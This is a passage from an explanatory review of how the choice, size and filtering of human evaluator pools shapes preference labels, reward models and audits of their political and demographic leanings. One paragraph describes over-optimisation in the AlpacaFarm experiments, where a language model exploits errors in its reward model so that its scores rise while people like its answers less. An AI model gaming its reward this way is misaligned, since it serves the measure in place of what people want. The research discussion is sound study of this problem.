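Despite this disagreement over individual pairs, MultiPref's expert and crowd labels put the six models in the same order. The two pools in MT-Bench also agreed on the order of its six models. Win rates are averages, so opposite disagreements cancel out. For example, if experts prefer model A's answer to one question and crowdworkers prefer model B's, and the reverse happens on a second question, each model has the same win rate in both pools over the two questions.

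Luck played a part too. Two models can swap places when the gap between their win rates is small compared with the shift from changing the pool. The closest two models in MultiPref were 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculates that they had a 38% chance of swapping. A longer list squeezes more models into the same range of win rates, so the gaps shrink. Jha estimates the chance that a change of pool would move at least one model:

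| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |
| 50 | 0.4 points | nearly 100% |

These estimates are rougher than they look. The 28% for six models assumes that the models are evenly spaced, but the real list had one gap of 11.1 points and four of less than three. If one pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance that at least one pair swaps can't be as low as 28%. Applying the same formula to the real gaps gives about 60%. Jha notes in support that the 28% matches the result of repeatedly resampling the real data, but this is probably a coincidence, since resampling the items measures something different from drawing a new pool.

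The general point still holds, because longer lists of models have smaller gaps between scores, and the 28 models that Petrova and colleagues studied were ranked differently by different age groups. But such changes may not matter much when two models are only 0.4 points apart, because a user loses very little by getting the wrong one.

### Filtering out inconsistent evaluators

Developers also change their pools after recruitment by removing people whose judgements look unreliable. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the labels. It used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Since everyone rated every prompt, one can leave out half the people and see which verdicts change.

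Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation across random sets of that person's ratings, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of the evaluators rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Filtering out inconsistent people therefore makes the pool stricter, whether or not it makes the labels more reliable.

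Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five evaluators for each of 150 prompts and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the evaluators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts, or 7%. Their summary says that filtering flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which is probably the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. A developer who removes inconsistent people makes only the first of these changes, so 11% is the better estimate.

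Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately favoured borderline prompts, where majorities flip easily. They aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts would flip if half of the evaluators were removed at random, which would be the natural comparison.

This filter may also remove the wrong people. PluriHarms contains prompts at every level from harmless to clearly dangerous, so two prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. The measure could therefore count a careful person as inconsistent for giving a low rating to a harmless question about self-harm and a high rating to a dangerous one. Some other ratings the researchers cite are harder to defend. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and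 a nearly equivalent request in different words at 0. In PRISM, one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Demographic records would probably not reveal the filter's effect. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the difference in consistency between people. Li and colleagues found that personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when they included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. A developer could remove the less consistent half of the pool, leave its demographic mix nearly unchanged and still get noticeably stricter labels. A pool can have skewed views even if it matches the population on every recorded trait.

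### From labels to reward models

Jha conjectures that the choice of pool matters more for reward models than for rankings, because a reward model learns from individual labels. However, training also averages over thousands of labels, so if experts and crowdworkers differ only by chance on each pair, most of the differences will cancel in the weights, much as they do in a win rate.

A consistent difference in taste between the pools would not average out, and it might not show up in a ranking of the models. Suppose that, 60% of the time, crowdworkers pick the longer of two answers and experts pick the shorter. If every model gives the longer answer in half of its comparisons, length helps no model overall, and the two pools can rank the models identically. But a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels will score the longer answer about 0.41 points higher than the shorter one, while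 one trained on the experts' labels will score it about 0.41 points lower.

Two pools could therefore produce identical rankings but quite different reward models, or disagree on many pairs and still produce nearly the same reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering evaluators would improve a reward model. To find out, researchers have to train reward models on labels from different pools and compare the scores.

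## Experiments that retrain models on different evaluators

Only a few research teams have changed the evaluators, retrained a model on each set of labels and compared the results. PRISM's sampling experiment had participants choose among finished models and did not retrain any. The retraining experiments vary who the evaluators are, how many there are, or how noisy their labels are. They also measure success in quite different ways, and the choice of measure can determine whether a larger or broader pool appears to help.

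### InstructGPT's held-out contractors

The best-known example is the test described earlier, in which Ouyang and colleagues left out one fifth of InstructGPT's contractors at a time. Their reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors they had trained on and 69.6% by the others. (An appendix has the two figures the other way round, which would mean that the models predicted strangers better than familiar people. The main text describes 69.6% as a small decrease, so the appendix probably swapped the labels.)

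The 2.8-point drop is uncertain by about one point, and it might be larger for a better reward model. Contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so a perfect model of their shared preferences could have predicted between 73% and 84% of individual choices, depending on how unevenly the disagreement was spread across comparisons. A less accurate model may not have learned its evaluators' preferences well enough for its accuracy to drop much on new people's choices.

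The test reveals little about the public because all the contractors had come through the same hiring process. It also does not show the effect of pool size, since every model learned from the judgments of about 32 people.

Accuracy depends only on which answer a reward model scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose 60% of applicants prefer the essay answer to the grant answer, and one reward model is trained on a pool with this split and another on a pool that splits 80–20. Both models favour the essay answer, so both correctly predict 60% of applicants' choices. But their score gaps are 0.41 and 1.39, and the larger gap is enough to make the grant answer nearly disappear after strong training. A held-out accuracy test can therefore completely fail to detect a skewed pool until the skew reverses the ranking.

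Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test with people from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. These people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did. They were a somewhat broader group, but the comparison was easy. GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, and the training contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85% of the time, so people with quite different tastes could agree that InstructGPT was better.

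### Separate models for women and men, liberals and conservatives

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

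The answers came from a language model without safety training. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy, so participants would see a wide range of views. All groups drew from the same 1,761 prompts and answers, which avoids a weakness of PRISM, where men and women may have talked to the models about different things.

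Ali and colleagues report that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, where 18% is the reduction in odds. If 30% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 26% of men would. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals, and Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants.

The researchers then trained one model on women's toxicity ratings and another on men's, using the same number of ratings for each. They did the same with liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, and with White and Black participants' ratings. They used DPO, which leaves the reward implicit, so there were no separate reward models to inspect. The base model also affects the result, so they repeated each comparison on seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers.

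Training on women's toxicity ratings produced answers that scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than training on men's. Answers scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. (The paper's introduction lists these differences as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 points.) The researchers found no significant effect on the quality they had not trained for. For example, the model trained on women's toxicity ratings scored about the same on emotional awareness as the one trained on men's.

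In all three comparisons, GPT-4o-mini gave the better score to the model trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly. One plausible reason is that harsher evaluators mark more answers as bad, which gives training more examples of what to avoid. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but this does not show whether Black participants would have found the model trained on White participants' ratings more emotionally aware. The experiment shows that changing the evaluators changed the model, but not that each group got a model it liked better.

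### How much of the difference comes from the groups?

People within each of these groups often disagreed about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. A "women's model" is therefore an average of differing views, and a different sample of women might have produced a noticeably different model.

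The samples were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Because the numbers were equal, the model for White participants also had at most 690. The survey software chose each person's five answers at random, so 690 ratings would cover only about a third of the 1,761 answers, and the two groups would have rated only some of the same ones. Some of the difference between the models could come from which answers each group happened to see.

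Repeating the comparison on seven models doesn't solve this problem, because all seven learned from the same ratings. If the sample of Black participants included some unusually lenient people, every model would learn their leniency. The reported p-values (0.010 for politics, 0.001 for ethnicity and 0.002 for gender) are evidence that the effect was consistent across models, but not that it would recur with newly recruited participants. A useful control, missing from the main results, would be to divide the women at random into two halves and train a model on each. If those two models also differed by three or four points, chance differences between raters could explain the original gender result.

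Two groups with equal numbers of ratings can also differ in other ways. About half the participants lived in Germany and took the survey in German. If most of the Black participants lived in the United States, the comparison by ethnicity was partly a comparison between countries.

Despite these problems, training separate models shows differences between groups that training on a mixed pool hides. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a training method for minority groups, starts from the observation that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences.

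### The combining rule mattered more than the mix

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters, keeping the participants the same. About three people had rated each answer, and their ratings differed by at least one step on the scale in 85% of cases. The researchers measured how much each method lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
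|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 points |
| Majority vote | 15.8 points |
| Use only the first person's rating | 14.6 points |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than majority vote did, which is more than twice the difference between the women's and men's models. The researchers attribute this to the information in people's disagreement, but the datasets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 training examples, majority vote at most 1,761, and unanimous answers about 260. The small dataset may largely explain the poor result for unanimous answers.

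Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer, since both leave one rating per answer, and averaging still did better by 7.1 points. If two people strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the majority label is "strongly disagree", which ignores the third person's rating, while the average rounds to "disagree". If three people choose three different points on the scale, there is no majority. A majority vote among about three people did hardly better than using only the first person's rating, so a developer who pays three people to judge each answer and keeps only the majority label may be wasting most of the money.

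Other technical choices had effects of similar size or larger. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 4.4 points more than a two-point scale. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, lowered it by 2.0.

The mix of evaluators could have a much larger effect than these figures show if the pool left out a group with sharply different views. The prompts here all concerned gender, the participants came from two wealthy Western countries, and the groups' opinions overlapped a great deal. Still, a developer who recruits a balanced pool and then discards the minority's ratings on every answer loses much of the benefit of that balance.

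### One simulated judge against thirteen

Researchers rarely know how much of the disagreement among human evaluators is error. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) instead simulated evaluators with language models and added a known amount of error. They produced one set of labels using GPT-4 with a single prompt, and another using 13 simulated evaluators that differed in language model, prompt format and the examples in the prompt. They flipped 25% of this pool's labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

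For each version, the researchers trained a reward model and used it to improve a small language model. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

| Source of the labels | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| No preference labels (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated evaluators, with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

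The single judge improved the model by six points, and the varied pool did not improve it. Dubois and colleagues changed the variety of judges and the amount of label noise together, so this result does not show that small pools are better. Randomly flipping labels shrinks the more popular answer's lead without changing which answer is more popular. If 80% of the original labels favour an answer, 65% still do after the flips, and the gap between the two answers' reward scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62. Because the flips halve every majority's margin, the reward model needs at least four times as many labels to detect the majority preference equally well. The noise alone could have caused most of the difference between the two results.

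When the researchers trained a language model on human labels, the reward model's scores for its answers kept rising, but after a while people started to like the answers less. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens when a language model exploits errors in the reward model. The researchers saw the same decline when they trained on the noisy pool's labels and had the simulated evaluators judge the answers, but not when the single GPT-4 judge both supplied the labels and judged the answers. Over-optimisation was strongest when they combined 13 evaluators with random label flips, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone.

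They also measured how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 10% for the GPT-4 judge and 35% for humans. For the 13 simulated evaluators, it was 26% before the flips and 43% after, so the flips made them less consistent than the humans they were meant to imitate.

The 55% for human labels is probably somewhat inflated. Dubois and colleagues chose 16 of 34 candidates, all of whom agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions, and had this group both label the training data and judge the finished models. A model trained on these people's preferences, including their liking for longer answers, had an advantage when the same people judged it. This makes the GPT-4 judge's 50% more impressive, but that result doesn't show that one AI judge can represent the public, because the people who judged the models were themselves a small, screened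 pool.

### Ten human evaluators or a hundred

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) came much closer than Ali and colleagues or Dubois and colleagues to changing only the number of people. They used simulated robots like those in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work. Real crowdworkers had watched pairs of clips of a running or hopping robot and picked the better clip in each pair. Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of these people while keeping the total number of pairs the same. They then used each reward model to train a robot and measured the robot's performance on a standard benchmark, where higher scores are better.

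Statistical theory suggests that the larger pools should have been more informative about what people in general prefer. The full dataset had about 2,000 pairs, so each person labeled about 200 pairs in a pool of ten and about 20 in a pool of a hundred. If two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, the ten people's labels carry as much information about the population's average taste as about 180 independent labels, and the hundred people's labels carry as much as about 1,030.

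Three of the four methods did worse with more evaluators. PrefMMT, a reward model that processes a whole clip before scoring it, declined the most. Two simpler methods, one of which tries to filter out wrong labels, declined less. The fourth method, PrefMoE, did about equally well with every pool. It extends PrefMMT by combining four scoring components and varying their weights from clip to clip.

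PrefMoE and PrefMMT scored almost the same with ten evaluators. With a hundred, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on the benchmark and PrefMMT averaged 77.4. Since PrefMoE's score hardly changed, PrefMMT probably lost around seven points as the pool grew. In a separate test, flipping an extra 10% of the labels at random lowered PrefMMT's score by about 6.8 points, a similar drop.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicting criteria among evaluators. Some people judging the hopping robot, for instance, may care more about a stable gait and others about forward progress. A reward model that fits a single set of criteria to everyone's judgments ends up with a poor compromise. PrefMoE can weight stability more in some clips and progress more in others, but it still gives each clip one score for everybody, so it can't fit both judgments when two people disagree about the same clip.

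Another explanation is that the benchmark does not measure what the larger pool wanted. Its fixed definition of success for these robots is mostly moving forward quickly without falling over. If the additional evaluators cared more about a smooth gait, a reward model that represented them accurately would produce a slower robot and a lower score. The simulator's reward is a good standard when everyone agrees that the task is to run fast, but it can't show whether a pool of a hundred people would be happier with the result than a pool of ten.

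Chance may also have played a part, since ten people could happen to be unusually careful or to prefer the qualities the benchmark scores highly. Yuan and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, but this evens out such differences only if each seed uses a new group of ten.

### Why a broader pool can lower measured accuracy

A similar problem arises with language models when developers test a reward model on labels from the same pool that trained it. This can make a broader pool look worse, as in the example of the admissions company. Its customers prefer the essay answer to the grant answer by 58% to 42%, while applicants as a whole prefer the grant answer by 54% to 46%. A reward model trained on a large pool of customers therefore scores the essay answer higher, while one trained on a large pool of random applicants scores the grant answer higher. The table gives the share of individual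 choices that each model predicts correctly.

| Pool used for training | Tested on customers | Tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 58% | 46% |
| All applicants | 42% | 54% |

When the company tests both models on applicants, switching to the broader pool raises accuracy from 46% to 54%. If it tests each model on the pool that model was trained on, accuracy falls from 58% to 54%, which might lead a manager to go back to recruiting customers. This second comparison is misleading because it changes the test along with the training data, and a divided population's choices are harder to predict than a uniform one's, however good the model is.

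Disagreement also brings the scores closer together, and the gap between two scores doesn't show whether people are indifferent or divided. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies this in a simulation that has known average rewards and spreads and draws ten votes on each pair. It compares an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one that outputs an average and a spread for each answer. In an ordinary model, smaller gaps weaken the language model's subsequent training. A developer who keeps the same training strength after broadening the pool will get a language model that has changed less, and may mistake this for a failure of the reward model.

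Adding evaluators can make the labels worse. *REALM* (2026) simulates pools of three to ten evaluators with known reliability, who label questions that have correct answers. In one setting, the pool has one reliable evaluator, and the rest answer almost at random. As the pool grows, models trained in the ordinary way on the combined labels perform closer to chance. With a pool of ten, a method that estimates each evaluator's reliability does up to 32.3 points better than ordinary training because it can identify the reliable evaluator.

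The arithmetic is similar for a choice between two answers. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and nine others guess at random, 54% of the pool's labels are right. With enough labels, the correct answer still gets a majority, but its lead is a tenth of what it would be with the accurate evaluator alone, so identifying it takes at least a hundred times as many labels. *REALM* trains language models to answer questions rather than score answers, but the same dilution would affect a reward model.

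The effect of adding people therefore depends on why they disagree with the existing pool. If the newcomers are guessing, they add noise to a question the pool had already answered. If they have different preferences and belong to the target population, the earlier labels were consistent only because these people were missing. In both cases, the retrained model predicts the original pool's labels less accurately. To tell the cases apart, a developer can ask the newcomers to judge some pairs twice, since people who guess will often contradict themselves. A developer can also test the old and new models against judgments from a fresh random sample of the target population.

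The number of people that seems sufficient also depends on the measure. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models to predict how people's labels would be distributed across categories. Replacing a single label per item with the distribution of 100 people's labels improved the models, and the paper measured how much of that improvement fewer people could provide.

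Three people per item gave 81% of the improvement in how closely the predicted shares matched the real ones, but only 51% of the improvement in how well the model identified items that divide people. The two measures did not converge until there were about 50 people per item. The first measure depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which a few people are enough to estimate. This experiment varied the number of labels per item along with the number of people, so it doesn't show how large a pool should be for a fixed number of labels. But it suggests that a developer who checks only average accuracy could stop recruiting long before the model can identify controversial questions.

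### Five thousand synthetic villagers

In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün studied who gains when one model is trained on everyone's preferences. They created 5,000 simulated people ("villagers") with ages, incomes, education levels and personality traits drawn from US statistics. Each villager chose between responses to ten everyday problems about money, work or relationships. The researchers trained a single model on all 50,000 choices with DPO. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the responses before and after training matched what each villager had preferred.

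More educated villagers gained slightly more from the training, with each step up in education adding 0.0008 to the improvement on a scale from 0 to 1. Even an effect this small is statistically significant with so many simulated people. The kind of problem mattered far more. The improvement was 0.075 smaller for relationship problems than for money and work problems. Education made a clear difference only for relationship problems, where each step added 0.0019. Age and income had no significant effect.

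Berber and Oğuztüzün did not vary the pool of evaluators. All 5,000 villagers were both the evaluators and the target population, so recruiting too few people or the wrong mix can't explain an unequal benefit. It would have to come from the way training combines preferences, the responses on offer, or the simulation itself.

The simulation is a serious concern here. The same family of language models, Llama 3, generated the data, served as the model to be trained and judged the results. The pattern survived when the researchers hid the villagers' profiles from the judge or shuffled them, which makes a bias in the judge less likely but doesn't show that real people with more education prefer what the simulated ones preferred. If Llama 3's output reflects a stereotype of how graduates want to hear about a family quarrel, the experiment measures how well training fits a model to that stereotype.

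### Why few experiments change only the number of people

Yuan and colleagues' robot study is a rare experiment that changes the number of distinct evaluators while keeping the total number of labels fixed. None of the language-model experiments above isolates the effect of the number of evaluators. This gap matters because developers have to decide how many people to hire, and theory suggests that the number needed varies a lot between matters of fact and matters of taste.

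One obstacle to these experiments is that existing datasets are poorly suited to them. To compare a group of 20 people with a group of 1,000, using 10,000 labels from each group, researchers need 20 people who have each given 500 labels. PRISM has 1,500 participants, but each had only about six conversations, so any 20 of them had about 120 in total. Company datasets with a few very active workers may have enough labels per person, but researchers can use them for this comparison only if the developer recorded who gave each label.

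New data would not be especially expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, and Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total. At Dubois and colleagues' price, collecting 10,000 comparisons from each of 15 separately recruited pools, five at each of three sizes, would cost about $45,000, plus the cost of recruiting and of testing the models on a separate sample of the public. Several pools of each size are needed because an experiment with only one pool of 20 could not separate the effect of having 20 people from the effect of having those particular 20.

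## Audits of finished models

Retraining experiments are rare, but many finished reward models are free to download. Researchers can audit them even if the developer never published anything about the evaluators. They look at which answers a model scores highly and ask whose preferences the scores resemble. An audit takes few resources, but it examines only the finished model, so it can detect a skew without showing where the skew came from.

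### Turning scores into opinions

Most audits compare a model with an opinion survey, because a survey records how many people in each group gave each answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 Pew Research Center polls into OpinionQA, a test with 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 groups of Americans. They tested language models, which give each possible answer a probability. Reward models give scores instead, so *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) added a step that converts the scores into a share for each answer.

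One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The auditor shows the reward model the question four times, each time with a different answer, from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". Suppose the scores are 1.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.6. The auditor raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives shares of 17%, 45%, 27% and 11%.

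Now suppose that the answers of one group of respondents split 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. To turn the model's shares into the group's, one has to move responses along the scale by 0.37 steps on average. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.37/3, or 0.88. For a whole survey, the formula is

Alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)]

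A score of 1 means that the model's shares match the group's exactly on every question.

The alignment score depends partly on how far apart a reward model's scores are. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the model would still rank the answers in the same order, but the shares would be 24%, 27%, 26% and 23%, and the alignment score would rise to 0.90. The rescaled model would look closer to the group even though it scores the answers almost equally.

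Elle distinguishes absolute alignment, the score itself, from relative alignment, the ranking of groups by how closely a model matches them. Elle considers relative alignment more important, arguing that reward models that rank answers the same way will produce the same language model. That claim is too strong, because the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their direction. If one reward model's gaps were a tenth the size of another's, a developer would have to train ten times as hard on its scores to get the same result.

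### A consistent order of groups

Elle audited seven open reward models, mostly in 2024, that had done well on a standard benchmark. Absolute alignment depended mainly on the model. Its value for PRISM participants, for example, ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two Pythia models from OpenAssistant.

The order of the groups was much more stable. Across the seven models, the average rank correlation on OpinionQA was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

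The models' rankings of groups were more similar for some traits than others. The correlation between rankings was 0.91 for income, 0.83 for party and 0.80 for age, but only 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity. The result about income is therefore better supported than the one about education.

The makeup of the evaluator pools does not easily explain this order. Less-educated Southerners do not resemble any of the pools for which good records exist. About nine in ten of InstructGPT's surveyed contractors had a degree, and OpenAssistant's volunteers were mostly young men who found the project online. One of the seven models, Starling, learned from GPT-4's judgements instead of people's. Since models trained on labels from such different sources rank the groups similarly, the similarity probably has another cause, such as similar pretraining text or the way the audit measures alignment.

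Elle also tested whether a prompt could steer a reward model towards a particular group. The prompts described a person from the group, told the model to answer as a member of it, or included an earlier survey question in which the person said they belonged to it. The effects were statistically detectable but very small, and the models usually matched a group better without the prompt. This is perhaps because ordinary preference data rarely mentions who is judging, so a reward model has little chance to learn how such a description should affect its scores. A developer who discovers a skew probably can't correct it just by telling the reward model whom to represent.

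The models were less consistent about stereotypes. When Elle gave them a stereotyped sentence, its opposite and an irrelevant one, UltraRM and LLM-Blender tended to prefer the stereotype, while several others had no clear preference. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading open models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but favour gender and occupational ones, and that these tendencies partly cancel out in an overall score. Ranking higher on general benchmarks did not predict less gender or occupational bias.

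### Why other audits found a liberal lean

Santurkar and colleagues got a different result when they tested nine language models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were closest to the opinions of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Answers from OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans.

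| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

All four scores, including the one for liberals, are lower for text-davinci-003, the model trained on human feedback. It is "closer to liberals" only in that it matches them less poorly than it matches conservatives. On most questions, it put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Americans would.

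The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. People aged 65 and over were among the worst matched, and nobody that age answered the survey of contractors. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring who the evaluators were, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or contractors behind its production systems. They also found that AI21's model trained on human feedback still behaved much like a base model.

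*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports that three open reward models, including UltraRM, scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning statements on the same topics. The models scored 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Their preference for left-leaning statements was especially strong on climate and animal rights, but they preferred right-leaning statements on taxes.

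This may be consistent with Elle's result, since the two audits measure different things. Suppose a reward model scores the liberal answer to a two-option question 0.2 points above the conservative one, which converts to a 55–45 split. If liberals split 90–10, moderates 50–50 and conservatives 15–85, the model leans left but is closest to the moderates. Fulay and colleagues would report the lean, and Elle would report the match with moderates.

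Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, suggest that this kind of match often has little to do with anyone's opinions. They put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 language models, which tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models' choices were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the US population's than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions.

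A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem to represent whichever groups are most evenly divided. In the Pew surveys, these include low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic Americans, the groups that base models matched best in Santurkar and colleagues' study. The answers of widowed people and people aged 65 and over were furthest from an even spread, and these groups were among the worst matched.

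Elle's order looks partly similar, with low-income people near the top and people with strong ideologies near the bottom. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test reward models, so this explanation is a conjecture for the seven that Elle audited. It would be easy to check by calculating the order for a hypothetical reward model that gives every answer the same score. If that order resembles the real one, the audit mostly measured how divided each group is.

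Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think the liberal shift in OpenAI's models could also be an artefact, but Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held up when they changed the order of the answers.

The difference between the audits may come from the models, the measure or both. OpenAI's models learned from its own private data, whereas Elle's seven reward models learned mainly from public datasets. Elle tested the reward models before anyone had used them to train a language model. That training can make preferences much more extreme. The base models also differed, and an experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests that the choice of base model matters.

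Researchers trained new reward models on true and false statements instead of preferences. The statements came from four datasets covering science, everyday life and other subjects, and the researchers removed the little political content they found. They trained base models of three sizes on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting reward models still gave left-leaning statements higher scores than right-leaning ones.

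The labels in this experiment recorded which answer was correct, so evaluators' political views could have had little effect on them. Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording could explain the reward models' left lean, for example because false statements and right-leaning ones both contain more negations. This explanation was plausible for only one of the four datasets, and the cause remains unknown. The experiment still shows that a left-leaning reward model is not good evidence of left-leaning evaluators.

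### Unequal accuracy across groups

An auditor can also skip the opinion survey and test how well a reward model predicts different people's choices. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reward models this way, using the ratings that PRISM's participants had given to chatbot answers. It paired the answers each participant had rated and counted how often the model and the participant preferred the same one. For each participant trait, it compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates.

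| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points |

Religion seems to matter most, but it also has more categories than gender, and some of them are small, which exaggerates the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a model predicts everyone's choices with 65% accuracy, and the auditor has 200 independent pairs from each group. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the best and worst of ten groups, compared with about 6 points for three groups.

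The gaps between ethnic groups were smaller than those between religions, but the evidence for them is stronger because they were statistically significant for all nine models. One model had a gap of 10.1 points between religions that was not significant, while another had a highly significant gap of 5.8 points between ethnic groups. The tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat every pair as a separate observation, although each participant supplied many pairs.

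A group can have a lower agreement rate even if the evaluator pool included it, because its members disagree with one another more than other people do or chose topics on which preferences are harder to predict.

In a second test, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of various groups, and then scored the answers. Answers given as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, and those given as a Buddhist averaged −7.2. The averages were −5.3 for an American and −6.1 for a Latin American. These scores reflect how a language model imitates each group, and the imitations may be caricatures or differ in quality.

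Li and colleagues suggest that the mix of evaluators caused both the regional and the gender gaps. They attribute the high scores of Asian perspectives to the many data workers in Asia, those of North American and European perspectives to wider access to chatbots, and the small gender gaps to a balance of men and women among evaluators. These explanations are reasonable, but the audit didn't test them. Without records of who labelled the data, one could invent a similar explanation for almost any pattern of scores.

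### Values inherited from the base model

The main rival explanation is that a reward model gets many of its values from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at how the models scored a long list of one-word answers. Psychologists had already grouped these words into those about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and those about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

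Christian and colleagues first examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual goals, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflected values and not just a bias toward certain words. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words before preference training.

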